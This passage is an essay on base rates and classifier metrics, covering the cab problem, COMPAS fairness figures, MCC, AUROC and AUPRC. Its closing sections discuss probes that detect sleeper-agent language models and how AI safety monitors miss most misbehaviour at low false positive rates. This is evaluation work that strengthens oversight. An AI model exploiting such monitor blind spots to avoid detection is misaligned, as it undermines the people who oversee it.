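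*Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* draws this distinction with a Covid test. Someone with no symptoms, who has spent the past two weeks isolating at home, tests positive. The test's precision describes how it performs in the population and doesn't account for this person's precautions, so the prior should be lower than the population's prevalence. The article does not specify how much lower.

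The choice of base rate can change the answer a lot. Suppose the test has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, so that a flag multiplies the odds of infection by 80. If one in 20 of the people tested is infected, a flagged person has an 81% chance of being infected. For the person in isolation, a prior of one in 1,000 might be more reasonable, and the same flag then raises the probability only to 7%.

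Both figures can be right, because the flagged group contains people with very different priors. If each flagged person's posterior correctly used everything we knew about them, those posteriors would average to the precision. *Classifier uncertainty* (Tötsch and Hoffmann, 2020) uses prevalence in two senses. For a population it is the share of positives, and for an individual it is a prior, which earlier test results or other information can move away from that share.

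### A case belongs to many groups

The person in isolation also belongs to an age group, lives in a town and is perhaps a nurse, and each of these groups has its own infection rate. Philosophers call the question of which group's rate to use the *reference class problem*. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later gave the usual advice, to use the narrowest group for which one has reliable statistics. One can't narrow the group indefinitely, because a group that matches this person in every respect has only one member.

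The advice also fails when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the bank's investigators know how common fraud is among messages from unknown senders and among messages to business customers:

| Group that supplies the prior | Base rate | Probability of fraud after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Messages from unknown senders | 1 in 200 | 31% |
| Messages to business customers | 1 in 2,000 | 4.3% |

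A flagged message from an unknown sender to a business customer belongs to all three groups. Ideally, the investigators would count the fraud among messages of exactly that kind, but they may have labelled too few. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* describes the common view since Reichenbach as being that no inference is permissible in that case, and argues against it.

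A practical solution is to treat each fact about the message as evidence. An unknown sender multiplies the odds of fraud by about five, and a business recipient halves them. If the two facts are unrelated among fraudulent messages and among honest ones, the prior for this message is about one in 400, and a flag raises it to 18%. This calculation again assumes conditional independence, and both figures could be wrong if that assumption fails.

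The detector may already use the sender as an input. If so, someone who starts from one in 200 and multiplies the odds by 90 counts the unknown sender twice. The multiplier has to come from the same group as the prior. If the detector flags 95% of the fraudulent messages from unknown senders but also 4% of the honest ones, a flag in that group multiplies the odds by only 24, and the probability of fraud is 11% instead of 31%.

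Bayesians still seem to face this problem, even though for them a probability is a belief and not a property of any group. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller has proposed reading probabilities in medicine as beliefs when a doctor applies them to one patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should determine the belief. That seems right, since 5% and 0.1% are not equally good priors for a person who has seen nobody for two weeks, even if a prior is a belief.

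### The cab problem

Psychologists and philosophers have debated this question for decades through one puzzle. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) presents a case in which a cab hits someone at night and drives off. The city has two cab companies, Green with 85% of the cabs and Blue with 15%. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tests him in similar conditions, he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

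Their answer uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17 and the probability is 41%. In counts, if 1,000 cabs had such accidents, 150 would be Blue and the witness would call 120 of them Blue. He would also call 170 of the 850 Green ones Blue. The cab is therefore more likely to be Green, even though the witness called it Blue.

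The median and most common answer is 80%. When the experimenters left the witness out of the story, nearly everyone answered 15%, so people can use a base rate when it stands alone. When the story included the witness but not his answer, and people estimated how likely he was to say "Blue", they again answered 15%, although the stated rates imply 29%.

Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, concluded from about 45 such problems, given mostly to applicants to the Hebrew University, that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant. She could get them to use it by making the competing evidence seem less relevant. In one version nobody saw the cab's colour, but the victim heard an intercom, and the police found intercoms in 80% of the smaller company's cabs and 20% of the others. The arithmetic is the same as in the original problem, and the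 median answer was 48%.

The dispute is about whether 41% is the right answer. That figure depends on several premises, and critics have challenged them one at a time.

### Is 15% the right prior?

The first premise is that a cab in a hit-and-run accident is as likely to be Blue as a cab drawn at random from the city's streets. Nothing in the puzzle states this. If Green trains its drivers carefully and tracks them by satellite, while Blue does neither, Blue cabs might cause 90% of the accidents. The witness's report would then make it 97% probable that the cab was Blue.

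Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the two companies are about the same size but Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The median answer was 60%, closer to the Bayesian answer of 41%. They held that 41% is correct in both versions and that people use the base rate in the second because it suggests that Green's drivers are reckless. At least one later experiment found no difference between the versions. In the blog post *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, a statistician objects that neither version is fully specified, because both rely on unstated assumptions of independence or random sampling.

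The second version, however, needs fewer of these assumptions, because its base rate describes cabs in accidents, a narrower group than cabs in the city and closer to the case being judged. People who give this base rate more weight may be responding to the closer match, and not only to the story about reckless drivers.

*Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (2008, first published in 1981), goes much further. Cohen argues that a juror needs a probability for this particular cab, and that the mix of cabs in the city doesn't indicate whether a given cab is prone to accidents. Without information about accident risk, the juror should treat the two colours alike, which makes the prior 50% and the posterior 80%, the most common answer in the experiments.

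Cohen supports this with a medical example. A patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right for 80% of patients with either disease indicates B. The Bayesian calculation gives a probability of 19/23, or about 83%, that she has A. Cohen thinks it would be irrational for her to ask for the treatment for A. He argues that a hospital administrator may care about the success rate over many patients, but the patient cares about her own case.

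Counting patients shows what is wrong with this. Of 2,000 people in her position, 1,900 have A and 100 have B, and the test indicates B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 took Cohen's advice, 80 would get the right treatment, compared with 380 if they all asked for the treatment for A. Unless she knows something that distinguishes her from the other 459, she has no reason to expect to be among the 80.

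The 50% prior for the cab looks neutral but has a similar defect. If Blue has 15% of the cabs and half of the accidents, each Blue cab is between five and six times as dangerous as a Green one, and the juror has been given no reason to believe that. The participants don't seem to have thought the two colours equally likely either, since they answered 15% when there was no witness.

Cohen's objection is still right on one point, that a better prior should replace the population's rate when one is available. If the patient's mother and sister had disease B, 1 in 20 is the wrong prior for her. Bar-Hillel agrees. She thinks it is legitimate to use the share of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened instead of the city's share, provided that the local figure is known and not estimated.

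### What the court's test measured

Another premise is that the 80% is a recall, the probability that the witness says "Blue" when the cab is Blue. Levin argues in *A Misuse of Bayes's Theorem* that, in ordinary speech, "the witness is right 80% of the time" instead means that 80% of his statements are true. On that reading, the probability that the cab was Blue, given that he said so, is 80% by stipulation and needs no calculation.

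Levin is probably right about ordinary speech, and his reading may explain some of the answers, but it can't be true of this witness in this city. If four-fifths of the cabs he calls Blue and a fifth of those he calls Green are really Blue, then at least 20% of the cabs he sees must be Blue, and only 15% are. The puzzle also gives the witness's accuracy for each colour of cab, which is a recall. A witness with those two rates who watches 1,000 of the city's ordinary cabs will be wrong in 170 of the 290 cases in which he says "Blue", so testing him on ordinary traffic would not make the answer 80%, contrary to what a reader of the blog post suggested.

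The last premise is that the witness behaved on the night as he did in the test. Birnbaum (1983), in *Base Rates in Bayesian Inference*, treated him as deciding how blue a cab must look before he calls it Blue, and that decision can depend on how many Blue cabs he expects to see.

Suppose the witness's impressions of the two colours follow two equally wide bell curves, and that the court showed him equal numbers of each. He gets 80% of both right by drawing his line halfway between the curves. On the street, he knows Blue cabs are rare and moves the line to make as few mistakes as possible. He now says "Blue" for about 43% of Blue cabs and about 3% of Green ones. The likelihood ratio of a "Blue" report rises from 4 to about 14, and the probability that the cab was Blue is 71%.

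With this witness, the base rate counts as much as before, but it has also changed the likelihood ratio. The same may happen with a human reviewer who checks the detector's flags and learns that most of them are false. Software with a fixed threshold does not adjust to the base rate in this way, so in this respect a fraud detector is easier to reason about than a witness.

### How far the critics got

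Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, reviewed this literature and concluded that researchers had "oversold" the fallacy. He argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and more so when they have learned the rates from experience than when an experimenter states them. He also argued that few real tasks fit the simple Bayesian model well enough for it to serve as the standard of good judgement.

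The replies mostly accepted the first claim but disagreed about the second. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) found the critique persuasive but defended the Bayesian standard as useful. *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996) suggested that people who seem to neglect a base rate often have a different reference class in mind, which is not a failure to apply Bayes' theorem. Koehler's later response, *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research* (1997), proposed that researchers stop testing whether people use base rates "in a Bayesian manner".

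Gigerenzer (1991) takes the most radical position. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, he argues that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory, and that researchers thought they did because they ignored the difference between a single case and a relative frequency. Statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency don't assign a probability to a single cab, so for them the question has no correct answer. But a court or a bank has to act on the case in front of it, so it has to weigh the possibilities somehow.

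The critics have shown that the cab problem is a poor test of human reasoning, since an answer other than 41% may reflect a different view of the premises. But this doesn't show that a population's base rate is irrelevant to its members. Someone who rejects the 15% base rate has to use another number and should be able to justify it.

### A flag discards the score

The detector itself often knows more about a case than its flag reveals. The flag leaves out the score, so a case far above the threshold and one just over it look the same. Precision is an average over both. With the score in hand, we can replace r/f by the likelihood ratio of that particular score:

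posterior odds = prior odds × (how common the score is among positives / how common it is among negatives)

The two bell curves of scores in *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix*, centred on 0.25 for negatives and 0.75 for positives, can serve as an example. Because they are equally wide, the ratio of their heights at a score s has a simple form, e raised to the power 8 × (s − 0.5). If the threshold is 0.75 and one case in 100 is positive, the results are:

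| What we know about the case | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.70, not flagged | 5 | 4.8% |
| Score of 0.75, just flagged | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| Score of 1.00 | 55 | 36% |
| Score of 1.25 | 403 | 80% |
| Flagged, score unknown | 22 | 18% |
| Not flagged, score unknown | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The precision of 18% is more than twice the correct probability for a case that has just crossed the threshold, and less than a quarter of the correct probability for a case with a score of 1.25. Cases scoring 0.70 and 0.75, on either side of the threshold, differ in probability by only two percentage points, but an analyst who sees only the flags would assign them 0.5% and 18%.

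### Calibrated probabilities

Real scores rarely follow known curves, so developers estimate the link between score and probability from labelled cases. They can group the cases into bands by score and count the positives in each band, or fit a smooth curve to all the cases. The aim is *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% turn out to be positive. A calibrated classifier gives each case its own posterior, so the user does not need a single precision figure.

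Calibration depends on the base rate as much as precision does. Suppose the fraud detector's probabilities are calibrated on its balanced test set, but only one message in 1,000 is fraudulent in use. A message it scores at 60% then has odds of fraud of 1.5/999, a probability of 0.15%, and one it scores at 99% has a probability of about 9%. If only the base rate has changed, dividing the detector's odds by 999 corrects every probability. If the kinds of messages have changed too, the developers need new labels.

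Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are informative. A program that gave every message a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated at this base rate but useless. A program can also be calibrated overall but wrong about groups. For example, it might give 10% to a set of messages in which the fraud rate is 18% among those from unknown senders and 2% among the rest. This is another form of the reference class problem, and the remedy is to check calibration within as many groups as the labelled data allow.

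Such checks can be very informative when there are many cases. If two calibrated programs give probabilities 20 percentage points apart for several thousand messages, investigators can label a sample of those messages, and the share that is fraudulent cannot match both probabilities. If the programs disagree about a single message, its label will show whether it was fraudulent, but not whether 10% or 30% was the better belief beforehand.

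### Modelling the posterior directly

Moons and colleagues (1997) argued in *Limitations of Sensitivity, Specificity, Likelihood Ratio, and Bayes' Theorem in Assessing Diagnostic Probabilities* that researchers should skip the two rates and estimate the posterior directly. Their example was the exercise test for coronary artery disease. Its recall differed between groups of patients, such as men and women, so no single recall or likelihood ratio suited everyone.

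Their alternative is a regression model that takes the patient's sex, symptoms, history and test result together and returns the probability of disease. This is what a doctor needs, since she knows the test result but not whether the patient has the disease. If the result mostly repeats what the symptoms or history already indicated, the model gives it little weight, whereas multiplying the odds by a published likelihood ratio would count that information twice.

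However, the researchers need data on many patients like those the doctor will see, with all of these facts recorded. The model's predictions also depend on the base rate of the clinic where they collected the data. A doctor elsewhere has to correct for that, just as the fraud detector's users do, and she may find it harder to tell which part of the model still holds. Separate figures for b, r and f are cruder, but she can check and replace each one separately.

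### Equal precision, unequal errors

When groups have different base rates, a classifier can't treat them alike in every respect. This follows from the formula for the false positive rate that a target precision requires, here with the odds written out:

f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × r

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) compares two groups using the fact that the false positive rate equals the odds of being positive, times the ratio of false to true positives among flagged cases, times recall. Suppose a classifier has a precision of 70% and a recall of 60% in both groups. If half of the first group are positive, its false positive rate must be 1 × 0.429 × 0.6, or 25.7%. If 30% of the second group are positive, its rate must be 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.6, or 11.0%. A negative in the first group is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged,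 and this difference remains as long as precision and recall are equal across the groups and below 100%.

Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores defendants in American courts from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with the defendants' records over the next two years. Counting scores of 5 or more as flags, their data give these figures:

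| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Recall | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's reporters concluded that the program was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black defendants who reoffended to have not been flagged.

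Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. They argued that a judge who sees a score doesn't know who will reoffend, so the relevant figure is how often people with that score reoffend. By that standard, a flag meant much the same for both groups, with a precision of 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

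Both sets of figures come from the same table, but they measure different things. The judge needs precision to form a belief about a flagged defendant. The false positive rate is the risk that a defendant who would not have reoffended is flagged, and he can fairly complain that this risk depends on his group.

By the identity, if the program had reached the same precision and recall for white defendants as for black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27.5%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for about 17 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups. The rest reflects the lower recall among white defendants, which the threshold of 5 helped to produce. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. If scores are calibrated within each group,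 the two groups' positives can have the same average score, and their negatives can too, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The base rates are open to doubt. The records count new arrests and charges rather than crimes, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the table overstates the difference in reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found that a processing mistake left too many reoffenders in the data. This raised the base rates and distorted the precision but did not affect the false positive rate or recall, as expected when an error adds cases of one class without changing what that class is like.

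A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for black defendants. A flag would then be stronger evidence against a black defendant than against a white one, and a judge would have to consider the defendant's race to interpret it.

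## What F1, MCC, AUROC and other summary scores say about belief

To judge a flagged case, a person needs the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate. Papers that compare classifiers often lead with a single summary score instead, because it makes ranking easy. The three rates are independent, so any single score loses some of the information in them.

The table below gives eight common scores for the fraud detector at two base rates (b). The detector has a recall (r) of 90% and a false positive rate (f) of 1%. P is precision and N is negative predictive value.

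| Score | Formula | Probabilistic reading | b = 1 in 2 | b = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b·r + (1 − b)(1 − f) | Probability that the verdict on a random case is correct | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | (r + 1 − f) / 2 | The same, if half the cases were positive | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| F1 | 2·P·r / (P + r) | None for any real population | 0.942 | 0.151 |
| Informedness | r − f | How much more probable a flag is for a positive than for a negative | 0.890 | 0.890 |
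| Markedness | P + N − 1 | How much more probable fraud is after a flag than after no flag | 0.897 | 0.083 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | √(informedness × markedness) | None; it is a correlation | 0.894 | 0.271 |
| AUROC | Area under the curve of r against f | Probability that a random positive outscores a random negative | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of P against r | Average precision, with the threshold set at each positive's score in turn | 0.958 | 0.075 |

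(The formula for MCC holds when informedness and markedness are positive. If both are negative, so is MCC. The two areas assume that the detector outputs only "flag" or "no flag" and that chance breaks the ties.)

Balanced accuracy, informedness and AUROC depend only on how the detector treats each class, so they are the same in both columns. The other five change with the base rate. Accuracy rises when fraud is rare, but a detector that never flagged anything would score even higher, at 99.9%. Accuracy is the probability that a verdict is correct, but when fraud is rare, nearly all verdicts are about honest messages.

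### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two. At a base rate of one in 1,000, precision is 8.3% and recall is 90%. Their ordinary average is 49%, while F1 is 15%. In terms of the three basic numbers,

F1 = 2r / (r + 1 + f × (1 − b)/b)

so the false positive rate counts in proportion to the number of negatives per positive.

F1 also equals the number of true positives divided by the average of the number of flags and the number of positives. This gives it a probabilistic reading of a sort. Suppose we combine a list of the 910 flagged messages in the test set with a list of the 1,000 fraudulent ones. The true positives each appear twice and fill 1,800 of the 1,910 entries, so a random entry has a 94% chance of being a true positive. In practice, though, nobody faces a random entry from that list, since an analyst looking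 at a flagged message needs the precision and a victim of fraud wants to know the recall.

Powers (2015) makes this objection, among several others, in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*. F1 came from research on search engines, where there are too many irrelevant documents to count and nobody cares how many the engine correctly left out. Like precision and recall, it does not use true negatives. Powers accepts F1 as reasonable for people interested in only one class, but thinks a better measure always exists.

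Powers's main complaint about F1 is that guessing can raise it. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb otherwise. A program that always answers "noun" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, so its F1 is 0.947. Another program that recognises 90% of the nouns and 80% of the verbs has an F1 of only 0.936, although it can tell nouns from verbs and the first program can't. Powers reports that developers of language software raised their F1 by replacing statistical methods with such guesses.

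This happens when positives are common. When they are rare, flagging everything gives a very low F1 (0.002 at a base rate of one in 1,000), so the objection matters little for fraud detection. F1's dependence on the base rate matters more there. A classifier that scores 0.94 on a balanced test set can score 0.15 when one case in 1,000 is positive, and readers can't see that drop in a paper that reports only the balanced score.

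### Informedness and markedness

Informedness, which medical researchers call Youden's index, is the probability that a classifier flags a positive case minus the probability that it flags a negative one. In *Evaluation*, Powers (2020) describes it as the edge of a gambler betting at fair odds, who breaks even in the long run by guessing and wins every time with certain knowledge. He interprets it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess.

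The fraud detector fits this reading exactly. Imagine a program that is given the true class of 89% of messages and flags one in 11 of the rest at random. It would flag 0.89 + 0.11/11 = 90% of fraudulent messages and 0.11/11 = 1% of honest ones. The real detector has the same confusion matrix, though it needn't work this way.

Markedness turns the question round. It is the probability of fraud after a flag minus the probability of fraud after no flag, so it measures how much the verdict matters to someone who sees only the verdict. In the test set those probabilities are 98.9% and 9.2%, a gap of almost 90 percentage points. At one in 1,000 they are 8.3% and 0.01%, and the gap is about 8 points. The two scores are linked by the share of cases flagged, q:

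markedness = informedness × b(1 − b) / (q(1 − q))

Markedness and informedness are equal when the detector flags as many cases as there are positives. Precision, recall and F1 are then also equal to one another. When positives are rare and flags are much more common, markedness is far lower than informedness.

Informedness can also be the same for two detectors whose flags differ greatly in strength as evidence. The second detector described in the first section has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 10%. Its informedness is 0.89, the same as the first detector's, and on the balanced test set its accuracy, markedness and MCC also match. Its F1 is slightly higher, at 0.947. But a flag from the second detector multiplies the odds of fraud by 9.9 instead of 90. At a base rate of one in 1,000, its precision is 1.0%, against 8.3% for the first. Informedness is recall minus the false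 positive rate, so a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 10% cancels a rise in recall from 90% to 99%, whereas the odds after a flag depend on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate.

### MCC against its rivals

MCC is the ordinary correlation between the true class and the verdict when each is coded as 0 or 1. In counts, with TP, FP, TN and FN for the four cells, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

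Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 because it is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, extend the argument to informedness and markedness. A high MCC guarantees that recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high. High informedness guarantees only that recall, specificity and at least one of the other two are high, and a high F1 guarantees only high precision and recall.

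They illustrate this with a classifier that produces 90,000 true positives, 10,000 false negatives, 1 false positive and 9 true negatives. Informedness is 0.8, which sounds good, but 99.9% of the classifier's negative predictions are wrong. MCC is 0.03, so a reader who relied on it would notice the problem.

According to Powers, the right score depends on what the two sides of the table represent. If one side is the truth and the other is a system being tested, he recommends informedness, because a system's score shouldn't depend on the mix of cases in the test. He recommends MCC when the two sides have equal standing, as when two people label the same cases and neither person's labels are treated as the truth.

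Chicco and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that informedness is the only one of these scores that measures how far a classifier is from guessing. In their simulation, three students copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. Informedness recovers those fractions whatever share of the correct answers is "yes", while MCC and markedness can be far from them. They also advise against comparing MCC across data sets. A classifier with 70% recall and specificity gets an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced set, while a better one, with 80% for both, gets only 0.3 where 5% of cases are positive.

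Their treatment of two similar examples weakens their case. The second example is a disease test with 100 true positives, 1 false negative, 5,000 false positives and 94,900 true negatives, which gives an informedness of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.14. They call this classifier well informed and warn readers not to take the low MCC as a sign of guesswork. But this is nearly the first example with the classes swapped, and there they called informedness misleading. Both scores are correct in both examples. Informedness describes the classifier, and MCC also reflects how rare one class is.

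A high MCC guarantees that all four rates are high only at the base rate of the test set, which limits its use for forming a belief about a case. The fraud detector has an MCC of 0.89 on its makers' messages, where all four rates are high, but its precision in use is 8.3%. Chicco and colleagues themselves say that if the base rate in the data is arbitrary, it may be best to ignore MCC and markedness. *Mind your prevalence!* rewrites MCC in terms of recall, specificity and prevalence to obtain a balanced version. This version removes the arbitrariness but does not measure precision where positives are rare.

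The choice of summary score can change which classifier ranks first. Chicco and colleagues trained four classifiers to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in tissue from 62 people. By MCC, a decision tree came first (0.447) and naive Bayes last (0.408), but by informedness, naive Bayes came first (0.444). The test sets held only about a dozen people each, so these differences may be noise. The four basic rates differed much more and would help a doctor more than either ranking.

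### ROC curves against precision-recall curves

The scores so far describe a classifier at one threshold. A *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and a *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall. AUROC and AUPRC are the areas under the two curves. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

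Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves mislead when negatives greatly outnumber positives. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and the ROC curves were the same. At one point on a curve, the classifier found 500 true positives in both cases, but it also produced 160 false positives with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Precision at that point fell from about 75% to about 25%, a drop visible in the precision-recall curve.

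They then re-examined programs that search for genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. On candidates from the genome of a worm, under 1% of which were real, RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. Of 33 published studies with large, imbalanced data sets, 22 used ROC curves and four used precision-recall curves.

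McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is a better score than AUROC whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that made the claim. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

Their argument starts from a formula for each area. Both formulas use the false positive rates found by setting the threshold to each positive case's score in turn. AUROC is one minus the average of these rates. For AUPRC, each rate is first divided by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold, and AUPRC is one minus the product of the share of negatives and the average of the results. In AUPRC, a false positive at a threshold that flags 1% of cases therefore counts 50 times as much as one at a threshold that flags half of them.

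If a classifier ranks a negative just above a positive, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare positives are. They recommend AUPRC for picking a few molecules for expensive drug trials, since only the top of the ranking matters. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where the serious mistake is missing patients with cancer because their scores are low. They also prefer AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use the classifier.

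They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair to groups of people in which positives are less common. Groups with higher base rates tend to fill the top of the ranking, so AUPRC favours improvements for them. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, the more realistic of two ways of optimising AUPRC made the ranking worse for the group with the 1% base rate. On four real data sets the effect was mild, with mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar, but it grew with the gap between those rates.

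The two sides are partly answering different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier want to know how well a finished classifier will work on a given population, and they say the test data should ideally have that population's mix of classes. McDermott and colleagues want to know which of two models is better, and a flatteringly high AUROC doesn't matter for that comparison.

Precision-recall and ROC curves are more useful than the areas under them for deciding how much to believe a flag. Each point on a precision-recall curve gives the posterior probability that a case above that threshold is positive, but only at the test set's base rate. Each point on a ROC curve gives a recall r and a false positive rate f, which a reader can combine with any base rate. Neither area can be converted into the probability that a particular flag is right. For example, the detector of hijacked agents with an AUROC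 of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks.

### Precision at a reference base rate

In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Wissam Siblini and others at the payments company Worldline write the earlier conversion rule in terms of counts. If b is the base rate of the test set and b₀ the chosen reference, then

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = b(1 − b₀) / (b₀(1 − b))

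The weight w makes up for the negatives that the test set lacks or has in excess. For the fraud detector's balanced test and a reference of one in 1,000, w is 999. The calibrated precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), the same 8.3% as before. ("Calibration" here has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities.)

Replacing precision with its calibrated version at every threshold gives a calibrated AUPRC, and the same substitution in F1 gives a calibrated F1. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses calibrated F1 in work on sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into separate features.

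Siblini's team wanted a fixed reference because the AUPRC of one fraud detection system was declining over time, but so was the share of fraud, and nobody could tell from the AUPRC whether the detector had got worse. With a fixed reference, a change in the share of fraud can't change the score. An older method achieved something similar by repeatedly discarding random cases until the test set had the desired mix. The formula and the older method agreed closely on a set of credit card payments, 0.17% of which were fraudulent.

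The reference base rate has to be realistic. On four data sets with fewer than 1% positives, a reference of one half made the calibrated scores rank models more like AUROC than like the original precision-based scores. At that reference, each false positive counts for less than a hundredth of its weight in the original scores. Siblini's team suggests using a past average when monitoring a system, and the lowest base rate one expects when deciding whether to launch it.

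### Recall at a low false positive rate

AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but most of that range is useless when positives are rare. Above a false positive rate of 1%, a flag can't multiply the odds that a case is positive by more than 100, since recall can't exceed 100%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a flag is then right at most about 9% of the time. So more than 90% of flags are wrong across 99% of the range that AUROC averages over.

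AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the rate a user tolerates. Suppose one detector gives half of the fraudulent messages higher scores than any honest message and can't tell the rest from honest ones. Another sorts messages into two piles, and its upper pile contains 75% of the fraud and 25% of the honest messages. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose also that one message in 1,000 is fraudulent and the user tolerates a false positive rate of 0.1%. The first detector then catches 50% of the fraud, and 33% of its flags are right. The second can only flag a few messages at random from its upper pile, so it catches 0.3% of the fraud, and 0.3% of its flags are right.

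A better report states the recall at one or more low false positive rates, because dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio. In 2024 Anthropic published results for probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on *sleeper agents*, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they see a particular trigger. The AUROCs were between about 97% and 99%. The researchers later gave the recall of one probe at three false positive rates, from which the rest of this table follows for a base rate of one in 1,000:

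| False positive rate | Recall | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability that a flag is right | True and false flags per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 256 | 20% | 256 and 999 |
| 1% | 89.5% | 89 | 8% | 895 and 9,990 |
| 5% | 96.8% | 19 | 2% | 968 and 49,950 |

The AUROC is the same for all three rows. Someone deciding whether to act on a flag would treat 20% very differently from 2%, and would also want to know that the stricter threshold misses three-quarters of the misbehaviour. The base rate here is an assumption, and the researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the figures may differ for a model that learned to misbehave in some other way.

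Privacy researchers adopted this kind of reporting earlier. They study whether an attacker can tell that a person's data was used to train a model, and some attacks with good average accuracy identified nobody at a realistic threshold. Evaluations of AI monitors have been slower to adopt it. Of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, one reported recall at a fixed false positive rate.

The most detailed later results come from text classifiers, which are a different kind of detector from probes. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B to recognise unsafe prompts and responses. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, it averaged 80.6% accuracy and 76.9% recall over nine benchmarks, but its false positive rate was 15.3%. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate was 1% reduced recall to 13.8%. On two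 of the benchmarks, recall fell to zero from 89% and 97% at the ordinary threshold.

Without the written reasoning, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe text at a false positive rate of 1%, although reasoning generally improved accuracy. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence. When the model reasons first, the probability it gives to "unsafe" usually ends up close to 0 or 1, even when its answer is wrong. In one example, reasoning raised the probability it gave to "unsafe" for a harmless message from 9% to 99%. No threshold can separate such an error from a correct flag that also scores 99%.

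If one text in 1,000 were unsafe, the average figures imply that a flag from the reasoning classifier would be right about 0.5% of the time at its ordinary threshold and 1.4% at the strict one, compared with 3.9% for the version without reasoning. A developer who compared the two versions by accuracy would probably choose the reasoning version, even though its flags are less likely to be right.

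## How uncertain the rates are after a finite test

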